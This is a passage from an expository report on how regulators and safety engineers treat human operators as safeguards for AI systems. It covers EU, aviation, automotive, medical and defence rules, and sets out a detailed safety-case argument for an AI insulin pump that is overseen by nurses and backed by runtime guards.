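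Tests cost far more than checklists, and their results may not carry over from one hospital to another. It is also unclear whether to repeat them after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when a checklist gives unclear results. It would be better to add one whenever safety depends heavily on the overseer, because a system can clearly pass a checklist even when nobody notices its errors.

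As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, which would probably include the pump.

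If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first pump of a model before August 2028, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The Commission can also limit Article 14's requirements where the safety law covering a product gives at least equal protection.

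Article 14 will not apply directly to aircraft or cars. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group. The EU plans to write corresponding requirements into those sectors' own laws.

### Aviation: levels of AI and a realistic role

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI by how it shares work with people. EASA (2026) describes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
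| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

If the insulin pump were aircraft equipment, it would be at Level 2. EASA does not consider it enough to place a human "in the loop". It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and how the developer has dealt with alerts, explanations, overrides and training.

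EASA has not yet turned this approach into binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). In June 2026 it published a draft third issue of its guidance, extended to Level 3. At that level the user may be remote or absent, according to EASA's announcement. The agency took comments until 12 August, and its September paper still listed both documents as proposals.

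EASA's certification specification CS 25.1302 for large aeroplanes already requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously, and to let the crew intervene as the task requires. Applicants can support their case with analysis, evaluations and tests, but the specification sets no minimum share of pilots who must succeed. Predictability is much harder to show for a learned component.

Human checking can also reduce what a developer has to prove about the AI itself. EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone or something fully and independently verifies its outputs. That is sensible if the verification works. If the verifier is a person who sees hundreds of correct outputs for every wrong one, the organisation should first show that this person catches the wrong ones.

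By contrast, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the European Commission's draft guidelines a high-risk AI system remains high-risk even if its developer adds a person to the process.

### Cars: controllability, misuse and the safety case

Carmakers have long had a way to count the driver as a safeguard. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for malfunctions in a car's electronics, they assess how severe the harm from a malfunction could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how many drivers could avoid the harm. They class the situation as "simply controllable" if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, "normally controllable" if between 90% and 99% could, and "difficult to control or uncontrollable" if fewer than 90% could.

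A better controllability rating reduces the work engineers must do on the electronics. For the most severe and frequent situations, each step up in controllability lowers the required safety level by one grade. Boeing's optimistic assumption about pilots had a similar effect on MCAS.

The standard's guidance accepts a test in which all 20 drivers succeed as support for the middle rating. But as with the small takeover experiments, that result is compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%, so a car could receive that rating without anyone having shown that 90% of drivers would cope.

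ISO 26262 also would not cover a car that works as designed but does not brake for stationary vehicles. That case falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the limits of a correctly working system and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A driver who looks away because the system has always worked is misusing it in a foreseeable way, even if the manual forbids it. Developers must identify such misuse and reduce the risk, but they set their own criteria for how much remaining risk is acceptable. IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, also requires hazard analyses to consider foreseeable misuse.

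Chemical plants follow a cruder rule under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, which lets analysts credit an ordinary control system with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. If an operator responds to an alarm from that system, analysts usually apply the same limit to the alarm and the operator together, so they must assume that the combination fails at least one time in ten. This limit prevents extravagant claims, but it does not show that a particular operator will succeed even nine times in ten.

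The UN's vehicle rules treat drivers differently depending on how much of the driving the car does. Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to warn them if not. This design feature has a limit, since many of the drivers who crashed in Victor's study were watching the obstacle with their hands on the wheel.

Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, which lets the driver stop supervising. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a safe stop, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request. This protects people when the driver never responds, provided that the system detects that the driver needs to take over.

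The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must write a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the whole driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the global version of the rules (*ADS*, 2026). They must also test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor it in service. Auditors must examine the manufacturer's safety management, and virtual test tools must meet strict credibility standards (UN News, 2026).

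A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on a driver to catch routine errors, but people still affect the outcome. Waymo's car stopped correctly for the school bus in Austin and moved off only after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. A safety case limited to the driving software would not cover the agent's error. Draft guidance to the new rules discusses interactions between the system and its users, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but it creates no new obligations.

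### Medical devices: watching people use the product

Medical regulators come closest to requiring the kind of test the hospital needs. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to identify critical tasks, meaning those in which a mistake or omission could seriously harm someone. Representative users then perform these tasks with the final design under realistic conditions. Their training should resemble real users' training, and some time should pass before the test so that they can forget part of it.

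The FDA recommends at least 15 test participants from each group of users, but sets no pass rate. The manufacturer has to investigate each serious error, find its cause and decide whether a design change could reduce the risk. Fifteen people are usually enough to reveal most of the problems with an interface, but not to measure a failure rate. If all 15 nurses in a test caught a wrong dose, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%.

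A pump could also pass because the manufacturer left a critical task off its list. If the list included "respond to the overdose alarm" but not "notice a wrong dose when no alarm sounds", all 15 nurses could succeed without anyone testing the case of the septic patient whose pump displays a normal scale. The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case. Reviewers could use it to spot the omission by comparing the hazards that depend on the nurse with the tasks tested.

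In Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 require manufacturers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of errors caused by a device's design or the place where people use it. Guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency refers manufacturers to IEC 62366-1, an international usability standard. The standard sets out a process that ends in an evaluation with intended users but, like the FDA, sets no required success rate. It also distinguishes ordinary use errors from "abnormal use", which is deliberate conduct that the designer could not reasonably control. Manufacturers should not classify a nurse's over-reliance on a reliable pump as abnormal use, because it is easy to foresee.

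### Defence: authority and a lost signal

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and realistic testing. The directive does not set a single level of judgement for all weapons, or a rate at which operators must detect errors.

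The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a case study and imposes no requirements, but it shows why a well-designed interface can still fail the operator. In it, a soldier flies an armed drone that can finish an attack by itself if it loses her signal. Because the AI cannot tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones, she must confirm both the autonomous mode and the target, which protects her own side from an accidental command.

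The video cuts out several hundred metres from the target. The operator can no longer see whether the drone is still following the right vehicle, and she cannot abort the attack. Both confirmations worked as designed, but neither helps her notice an error after the video is lost. The case study concludes that commanders must settle the rules of engagement and recovery actions beforehand, which it calls a "human-before-the-loop" approach. It also recommends that operators learn what the drone does when it loses its target, and retrain when new versions of the AI behave differently.

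### Why regulators prefer processes to thresholds

The regimes differ in what they ask for, but few attach a number to the operator's success:

| Rules | Main demand | Required success rate for operators |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear guidance | Process, with tests suited to the action's importance | None in general; the safety case must justify its own claim |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design features | None |
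| EASA's AI proposals | Process and design features | No general rate |
| ISO 26262 | Hazard ratings backed by analysis or tests | 90% or 99% of drivers for the two better ratings |
| UN driver-assistance rules | Design features and monitoring in service | None |
| UN driverless rules | Process, tests and a safety case | None |
| US and UK medical rules | Process and tests with representative users | None |
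| US directive on autonomous weapons | Design features and realistic testing | None |

One reason is that the same rate may be acceptable in one setting but not in another. A nurse who misses 10% of wrong doses may be good enough if the pump rarely errs and harm develops slowly, but not if the pump errs every day. Langer and colleagues note that overseers also need different skills in different settings, from hours of vigilance in an automated car to ethical judgement in hiring. ONR does not tie its guidance to any technology and asks for analysis in proportion to the risk, so the organisation running the plant has to justify its own approach.

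The probability of a use error is also very difficult to determine, according to the FDA's guidance, which therefore gives more weight to how severe the harm could be. A fixed test would have a further weakness because developers could train operators to pass it. Casner's pilots handled every emergency perfectly when it came in the form they had practised.

Regulators of automated driving have made a similar choice. The draft UN rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, also contrasts the safety-case approach with a single performance metric. A manufacturer that must monitor its cars in service may find errors that the approval tests did not cover.

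These are good reasons not to set one threshold for every system, but they do not justify having no threshold. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any oversight could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept a justification written afterwards.

Regulators could instead require each developer to state in advance how often its operators may fail, and then to test that figure. Suppose the hospital that could tolerate a 10% miss rate wanted to show with 95% confidence that its nurses met that limit. They would need to catch all 29 errors in a test of 29 independent, realistic errors, because nurses who missed 10% of errors would pass such a test just under 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). If they missed one, the hospital would need a larger test. Testing would be expensive for one hospital, but a manufacturer could spread the cost over every hospital that buys the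 pump, as long as the nurses, patients and workloads in the test resembled those in the hospitals.

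## Building the safety argument around the operator

Even if nurses catch all 29 wrong doses in such a test, the safety case has to state where the claim about the nurse applies and what must stay true for the test to remain relevant. Researchers at the University of York publish guidance on making this argument for autonomous systems, and several of their examples concern an insulin pump.

### Inside and outside the operating domain

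*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, version 1.1, July 2026) divides safety assurance into eight stages, each of which produces part of the safety argument. The argument's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Developers support this with one claim about what happens inside the system's operating domain and another about what happens outside it.

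The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the developer claims the system can work safely by itself. If the developer describes it too coarsely, they may miss a hazard. For example, a developer who lists "doors" in the domain of an office robot may overlook translucent doors, which some sensors cannot detect. Similarly, "adult intensive care patients" would be too coarse if the pump handles patients with sepsis badly. The developer could instead include septic patients only if a doctor has ordered a target range since they were diagnosed. A patient who developed sepsis would then be outside the domain until the nurse entered that range.

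Developers list hazardous scenarios within the domain. Each combines what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the system's decision. In one of York's examples, the pump is monitoring a patient, the patient's blood sugar rises, and the pump leaves the infusion unchanged.

The safe operating concept describes how the system must behave to keep the risk from these scenarios acceptable. It defines "sufficiently safe", a definition Hawkins and colleagues leave to other guidance, and sets safety requirements for the whole system. It may also include a reduced operating domain, a tighter set of limits that applies in certain conditions, such as after a fault.

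One of York's examples for the pump is a requirement that alarms and warnings not unnecessarily distract intensive care nurses from their other tasks. Adding an alarm for every doubtful dose may help the nurse notice errors but break this requirement.

In the other example, the pump loses its connection to the patient's records. The developer may then prevent the pump from changing the infusion rate until the connection returns or a healthcare professional acts. A fixed rate is safe only while the patient's needs stay the same, so if the connection stays down for hours, the patient's safety depends on someone coming to the bedside. The developer therefore needs an operator claim here too, even though the safeguard looks purely technical.

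### Moving into and out of autonomous operation

For conditions outside the domain, developers have to support three claims: the system recognises when it is leaving the domain, follows a strategy that minimises risk while it is outside, and remains safe whenever it crosses the boundary. Hawkins and colleagues have developers draw a diagram of four states (inside or outside the domain, operating autonomously or not) and then consider how each move between them could go wrong.

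They consider a move out of autonomous operation safe "if control can be handed over successfully and within appropriate time", which is a claim about the operator. It is riskier for the system to leave its domain but continue operating autonomously, as the pump would if a patient had undiagnosed sepsis.

Developers can use a substitute signal when a system cannot detect the boundary directly. In York's example, an autonomous car uses its windscreen wiper sensor to detect when rain is too heavy for it to drive safely. The wipers switch to their rapid setting before the rain becomes that heavy, so the car detects the boundary early. A sepsis diagnosis is a worse signal for the pump because it reaches the record after the patient has become ill, so the pump detects the boundary late. The developer could use an earlier sign, such as a doctor's order for a sepsis test, but nurses would then receive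 more needless requests.

Hawkins and colleagues list five concerns about handing control to a person: the time it takes, poor monitoring, loss of skill, mistaken overrides, and confusion about who is in charge. They cite a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering. In the takeover experiments, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button. A developer who measured only that first action could underestimate the time needed for a safe handover more than tenfold.

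These concerns appear in a note, and notes in the guidance are only for clarification. Developers must look for unsafe transitions, but the guidance doesn't explicitly require them to test whether operators can take over. It also covers only work done before deployment, although its top claim covers the system's whole operational life. Someone else has to make sure the claims about the nurse remain true once she is using the pump.

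### Arguing for success and against failure

Sandom (2007), in *Success and Failure*, complained that safety cases often ignored human factors altogether, even though human factors are often cited as a cause of hazards. Sandom added that safety cases overlooked how often operators prevent a hazard from becoming an accident. He proposed that developers argue both that people will succeed as safeguards (the success case) and that the system keeps their errors under control (the failure case), using evidence from analyses of critical tasks and human error.

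The pump needs both cases, because an override can save a patient or harm one. In an invented example, the pump sets 10,000 doses, 10 of them dangerous, and nurses catch three-quarters of the dangerous ones. The success case alone would show dangerous doses falling from 10 to 2.5. But if nurses also override 1 in 500 of the correct doses, and a fifth of those overrides are dangerous, they add about 4 dangerous doses, for a total of about 6.5. If they override 1 in 200, they add about 10, for a total of about 12.5, and patients would be safer if the nurses never intervened.

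A test made up entirely of wrong doses can't reveal this problem. It would give a perfect score to a nurse who overrode everything.

### The pump's argument in full

The four-line safety case for the pump claimed only that "the operator will intervene". The hospital that accepts one uncaught dangerous dose in 10,000, with a pump that sets one in 1,000, needs a more precise claim:

**Top claim:** *When the pump sets a dangerous dose inside its operating domain, the nurse on duty corrects it before the patient comes to harm, at least nine times in ten.*

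1. *Noticing:* something leads the nurse to examine the dose while there is still time to correct it.
2. *Understanding:* she can tell that the dose is dangerous and not merely unusual.
3. *Choosing:* she decides to correct it, and picks a safe correction.
4. *Acting in time:* she completes the correction before harm begins.

A separate failure case claims that nurses' own actions create at most one further dangerous dose in 10,000, which is also an invented limit.

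To support the noticing claim, the hospital needs a list of the signs a nurse could perceive when each kind of error occurs. Analysts can compile this list from the diagrams that Larwood and colleagues use, because every exchange between person and machine in them leads to an "observe" step for the recipient. Simulated shifts with unannounced errors then show how often nurses notice these signs. The hospital also assumes that each nurse has at most two patients and takes blood samples on schedule. If a kind of dangerous dose gives no sign until the patient is already being harmed, the claim is false for that kind of dose, however attentive the nurses are.

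The best way to test a nurse's understanding is with pairs of cases that look alike on the pump's display. For example, the pump could sharply cut the dose in one case because a sensor is faulty and in the other because blood sugar really is falling fast. The assumption is that the nurse can get the information that distinguishes them, such as a blood sample or the doctor's latest order. The claim would be defeated if nurses did no better than guessing, or if they relied on the pump's explanation and went wrong whenever the explanation was wrong.

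A nurse who understands the error may still hesitate to correct it. The claim that she will choose to correct it assumes that she has the authority to change the dose without waiting for a doctor, and that the hospital will not punish a mistaken challenge made in good faith. Evidence can come from hospital policy, interviews, and simulations that include unusual but correct doses. A simulation in which nurses recognised the error but phoned the doctor and waited would defeat the claim. A single disciplinary case might also defeat it if it made other nurses reluctant to override the pump.

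The claim about acting in time needs a time budget. Suppose that a dangerous dose takes an hour to cause harm, and that the nurse needs 20 minutes to get a blood result, understand it and correct the dose. She must therefore start within 40 minutes of the error. If her only cue is a blood sample every two hours, and errors start at random times, the chance that she starts soon enough is

40 / 120 = 1/3.

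The top claim would be false for these errors even if she carried out every check perfectly. To catch them all, she would have to take a sample every 40 minutes, or 18 per patient in a 12-hour shift. The designers could instead use conventional software to limit how fast the pump can raise the dose. If an overdose then took at least 140 minutes to cause harm, a sample every two hours would be enough. The pump could still cut the dose quickly when blood sugar was falling.

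Testing each of the four claims separately would take a lot of work. If they were equally reliable, each would have to hold

0.9^(1/4) ≈ 97.4%

of the time. To show this with 95% confidence for just one claim, the hospital would need 114 trials without a failure, compared with 29 for a test of the whole sequence. It should therefore test the whole sequence. The four claims are still useful because they help the hospital choose which situations to include, and help it find the cause when a nurse fails.

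The pump would probably fail that test. The HEART estimate put the nurse's chance of missing a wrong dose at about one in four. If that is right, nurses would catch all 29 errors in only about one of every 4,000 tests. The estimate is too uncertain to be conclusive, but it gives the hospital good reason to add other safeguards before paying for the test.

### Matching evidence to claims

Each kind of evidence supports some of these claims much better than others:

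| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Gaps in that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse notices | Hazard analysis of the signs of each error; simulated shifts; audits of random doses | Nobody may have listed the error; errors are more common in tests than on the ward; audits find few errors |
| She understands | Paired test cases; experiments with wrong advice | Participants know they have a case to judge; real errors may be less familiar than the test cases |
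| She chooses correctly | Simulations with both wrong and unusual doses; interviews; reviewed overrides | In a simulation, she risks neither a patient nor her job; a log of overrides does not show which were right |
| She acts in time | Timed trials with every alarm sounding; clinical data on how fast harm develops | Averages hide the slowest responses; the trial may be better staffed than a night shift |
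| The whole sequence works | Simulated shifts; data from service | One shift cannot reproduce months of reliable operation; rare errors leave wide margins of uncertainty |
| Her own errors are under control | Usability tests; analysis of human error; reviewed overrides | Test users may be more careful; nobody may recognise a harmful override |

The middle column leaves out psychological theories, accident reports and calculated error probabilities because they can't directly show that these nurses will succeed with this pump. They are more useful for identifying what could defeat a claim, such as several alarms sounding at once. Experiments on other systems also provide mostly indirect support, since a driver who misses an obstacle differs in many ways from a nurse who misses a wrong dose.

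### Studying the ward as well as the pump

Most of the assumptions in the pump's argument are about the ward, such as how many patients the nurse has and whether she may act without a doctor. Developers seldom study these conditions systematically. Only one of the 22 York projects that Preston and colleagues reviewed used a method for understanding the wider work system.

That project, ASSIST, took an AI platform piloted in Copenhagen and adapted it for the Welsh Ambulance Service. The team organised its observations and interviews using the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model, which covers people, tasks, tools and technology, the organisation, and the physical and external environments. The team used the findings to recommend how the ambulance service should use the AI.

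The count of one in 22 may be a little unfair to the projects. The review's summary describes a project on medication management as focusing on the clinical system rather than the technology. Other projects covered more technical subjects, such as software on small satellites, where studying the workplace may have been less urgent. Still, if the pump's developer followed the usual practice in these projects, they would have little evidence for the assumptions about staffing and authority.

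Preston and colleagues warn that autonomous technology in intensive care could take nurses away from the bedside. This would weaken the claim that nurses will notice when something is wrong. A nurse who adjusts insulin by hand every hour sees the patient 12 times in a 12-hour shift. If the pump makes the adjustments, she may visit less often and have fewer chances to notice a problem. A simulated shift before deployment might not reveal this, because the ward's routines may take months to change.

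### Keeping the assumptions true after deployment

Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) expect some of the assumptions in a safety case to prove false once people use the system. Their process, described in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, helps designers and evaluators find claims about human interaction and record the conditions in which those claims hold. It uses two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to assess how design features support people's anticipation and control in a range of scenarios.

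For the pump, anticipation means that the nurse can tell what it is likely to do next, and control means that she can change what it does. In the sepsis scenario, an evaluator might find that the display supports anticipation poorly because it shows the current dose but doesn't indicate that the pump will keep using the ordinary range. The nurse may have good control, since she can enter a new range, but that control is of little use if she doesn't expect to need it.

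Evaluators repeat the process when they update the safety case, and also between updates to look for signs that the case needs revision. This is useful for the pump because nurses' ability to anticipate its behaviour could change even if the pump doesn't. For example, new nurses may be used to another pump model.

The people who can see an assumption failing often didn't write it. A ward manager knows when nurses have too many patients, but may never have read the safety case. *Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2025) uses "operational claim points" to connect arguments and evidence from operation to the risk arguments developers made at design time. The people running the system can then concentrate on the parts relevant to them. The manager would see the limit of two patients per nurse and which claims depend on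 it, without reading about how the AI component chooses a dose.

Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, looked for safety performance indicators that developers could take from the safety case itself. Their examples are cobots, robots that collaborate with people. They note that practical applications of dynamic safety cases, which change as evidence arrives from operation, remain scarce. The hospital would therefore have to work out many of its own triggers. Reasonable ones include:

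| Trigger for a revision | Claim it could defeat |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the AI component | Understanding, because nurses learned what to expect from the old version |
| The hospital uses the pump for a new group of patients | All of them, because these patients may be outside the domain |
| Nurses regularly have more than two patients | Noticing and acting in time |
| An audit finds a dangerous dose that gave no sign | Noticing |
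| Few nurses still have experience of setting doses by hand | Choosing and acting in time |
| Nurses challenge the pump much more or much less often | Any of them, until someone finds the reason |

If nurses challenge the pump less often, the pump may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped checking it. The hospital can find out which by auditing a random sample of doses.

For some triggers, the hospital should do more than revise the document. If an audit finds a dangerous dose that the nurse had no way of noticing, the hospital should immediately restrict the pump's use for similar patients, because it already knows that the claim that nurses will notice errors is false for them. If staffing has been poor for a few weeks, the hospital can restore it and then check whether nurses missed any errors.

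Triggers based on counts will sometimes go off by chance. Suppose the hospital checks the number of late responses every month, and starts a review whenever the number is so high that it would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. Even if nothing has changed, the probability of at least one needless review in a year could be as high as

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

A threshold of 0.4% would reduce this to about 5%, but the hospital would take longer to detect a real decline. The hospital should probably tolerate some false triggers, and the staff time spent on needless reviews, because a late review could lead to a patient's death.

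### The operator as a liability sink

A safety case can also harm the operator. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, describe how an operator can become a "liability sink", who absorbs the blame for outputs that they did not create and may not understand. The term comes from earlier work by Lawton and others. Critics can reasonably suspect that some developers keep a person in the loop partly to absorb blame, since making someone responsible for catching errors is easier than showing that they can catch them.

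Ryan and colleagues analyse the Uber crash in Tempe, among other cases. In 2019 prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, although accident investigators later blamed both the company and the operator. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Ryan and colleagues point out that a safety case may serve as evidence in legal proceedings after an accident. If a hospital justified the pump by writing "the nurse will intervene", a lawyer might later use that sentence against the nurse, even if nobody had tested whether she could intervene.

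They propose modelling responsibilities before anything goes wrong. Analysts write each one in the form "this actor is responsible for this occurrence", link it to the tasks and resources involved, and look for responsibilities that are missing, duplicated or in conflict. In the pump example, the nurse is responsible for entering a new target range when a patient has sepsis, but she needs a doctor's order first. The pump alerts the doctor if nobody has entered a range after ten minutes. If that doctor has just gone off duty, analysts would see from the model that nobody is responsible for giving the order.

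This analysis can't prevent unfair blame by itself, and a detailed list of the nurse's duties could make it easier to blame her. The hospital should therefore assign her a duty only if the safety case shows that she has the time, information and authority to carry it out. If she lacks any of these, the duty should go to someone who can fulfil it, such as the ward's management or the manufacturer.

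### Rescue without dependence on it

People do rescue failing systems, and a safety case that treated the nurse only as a source of error or a target for blame would overlook this. In the foreword to EUROCONTROL's *Human Factors Integration in ATM System Design*, a white paper on air traffic management, David Woods writes that exceptions, anomalies and surprises are inevitable, and calls human experience and expertise critical. The crew who flew the faulty Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed dealt with a failure that Boeing had not told them about. If a hospital stopped nurses from overriding the pump, it would prevent some harmful overrides but also any rescues like this one.

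This is a strong reason to let the nurse intervene, and to give her the information and practice to do it well, but a much weaker reason to rely on her in the safety case. Examples of successful rescues show that people can save a system, but not how often they will. *The Safety of Autonomy* makes the related point that autonomy does not remove the need to find single points of failure and eliminate or mitigate them. The nurse is a single point of failure if she is the only safeguard against a wrong dose reaching the patient.

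Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend trusting the AI component as little as possible. They would surround it with guards, simpler systems that check its behaviour while it runs, and add different kinds of protection in case one fails. Engineers can build some of the guards as conventional software and test them thoroughly. The whole system can then be very safe even if the developer can show little about the AI.

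They acknowledge that this is hard when the guard also needs AI to perceive its surroundings. A guard for a self-driving car, for example, has to recognise other vehicles. The pump is an easier case in one respect, because a second sensor can measure blood sugar, but no simple sensor can detect sepsis.

Guards are most useful when they catch the errors that the nurse would miss. Suppose that 7 of the 10 dangerous doses in every 10,000 are obviously wrong and the other 3 look plausible. The nurse misses 5% of the obvious errors and 70% of the plausible ones, or about a quarter overall. One possible guard is a simple dose limit that stops all the obvious errors. Another is software that recalculates the dose from a separate blood sample and the doctor's latest orders, and stops three-quarters of the plausible errors. With these invented figures, the results are:

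| Safeguards | Uncaught dangerous doses per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 2.45 |
| Nurse and dose limit | 2.10 |
| Nurse and recalculation | 0.88 |
| Both guards and the nurse | 0.53 |
| Both guards without the nurse | 0.75 |

The dose limit stops 70% of the dangerous doses but barely helps, because the nurse would have caught nearly all of them anyway. An analyst who assumed that she would still miss only a quarter of the remaining errors would estimate 0.74 uncaught doses and wrongly conclude that the dose limit was enough. The recalculation stops far fewer errors than the dose limit does, but it brings the number of uncaught doses below the hospital's limit of 1.

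With both guards, the hospital would meet its limit even if the nurse never noticed a wrong dose. She would still make patients safer, but the hospital would no longer have to prove that she catches nine errors in ten. The guards should also check the doses she enters by hand, since the table leaves out harmful overrides.

The designers still have to decide what happens when a guard rejects a dose. The pump could switch to a standard sliding scale that a doctor had approved for the patient, and call the nurse. The safety case would then need evidence that she answers the call before the standard scale becomes unsuitable. This claim still depends on the operator, but she would have an alarm and more time to respond, so the hospital could test it much more easily than a claim that she will notice a silent error.
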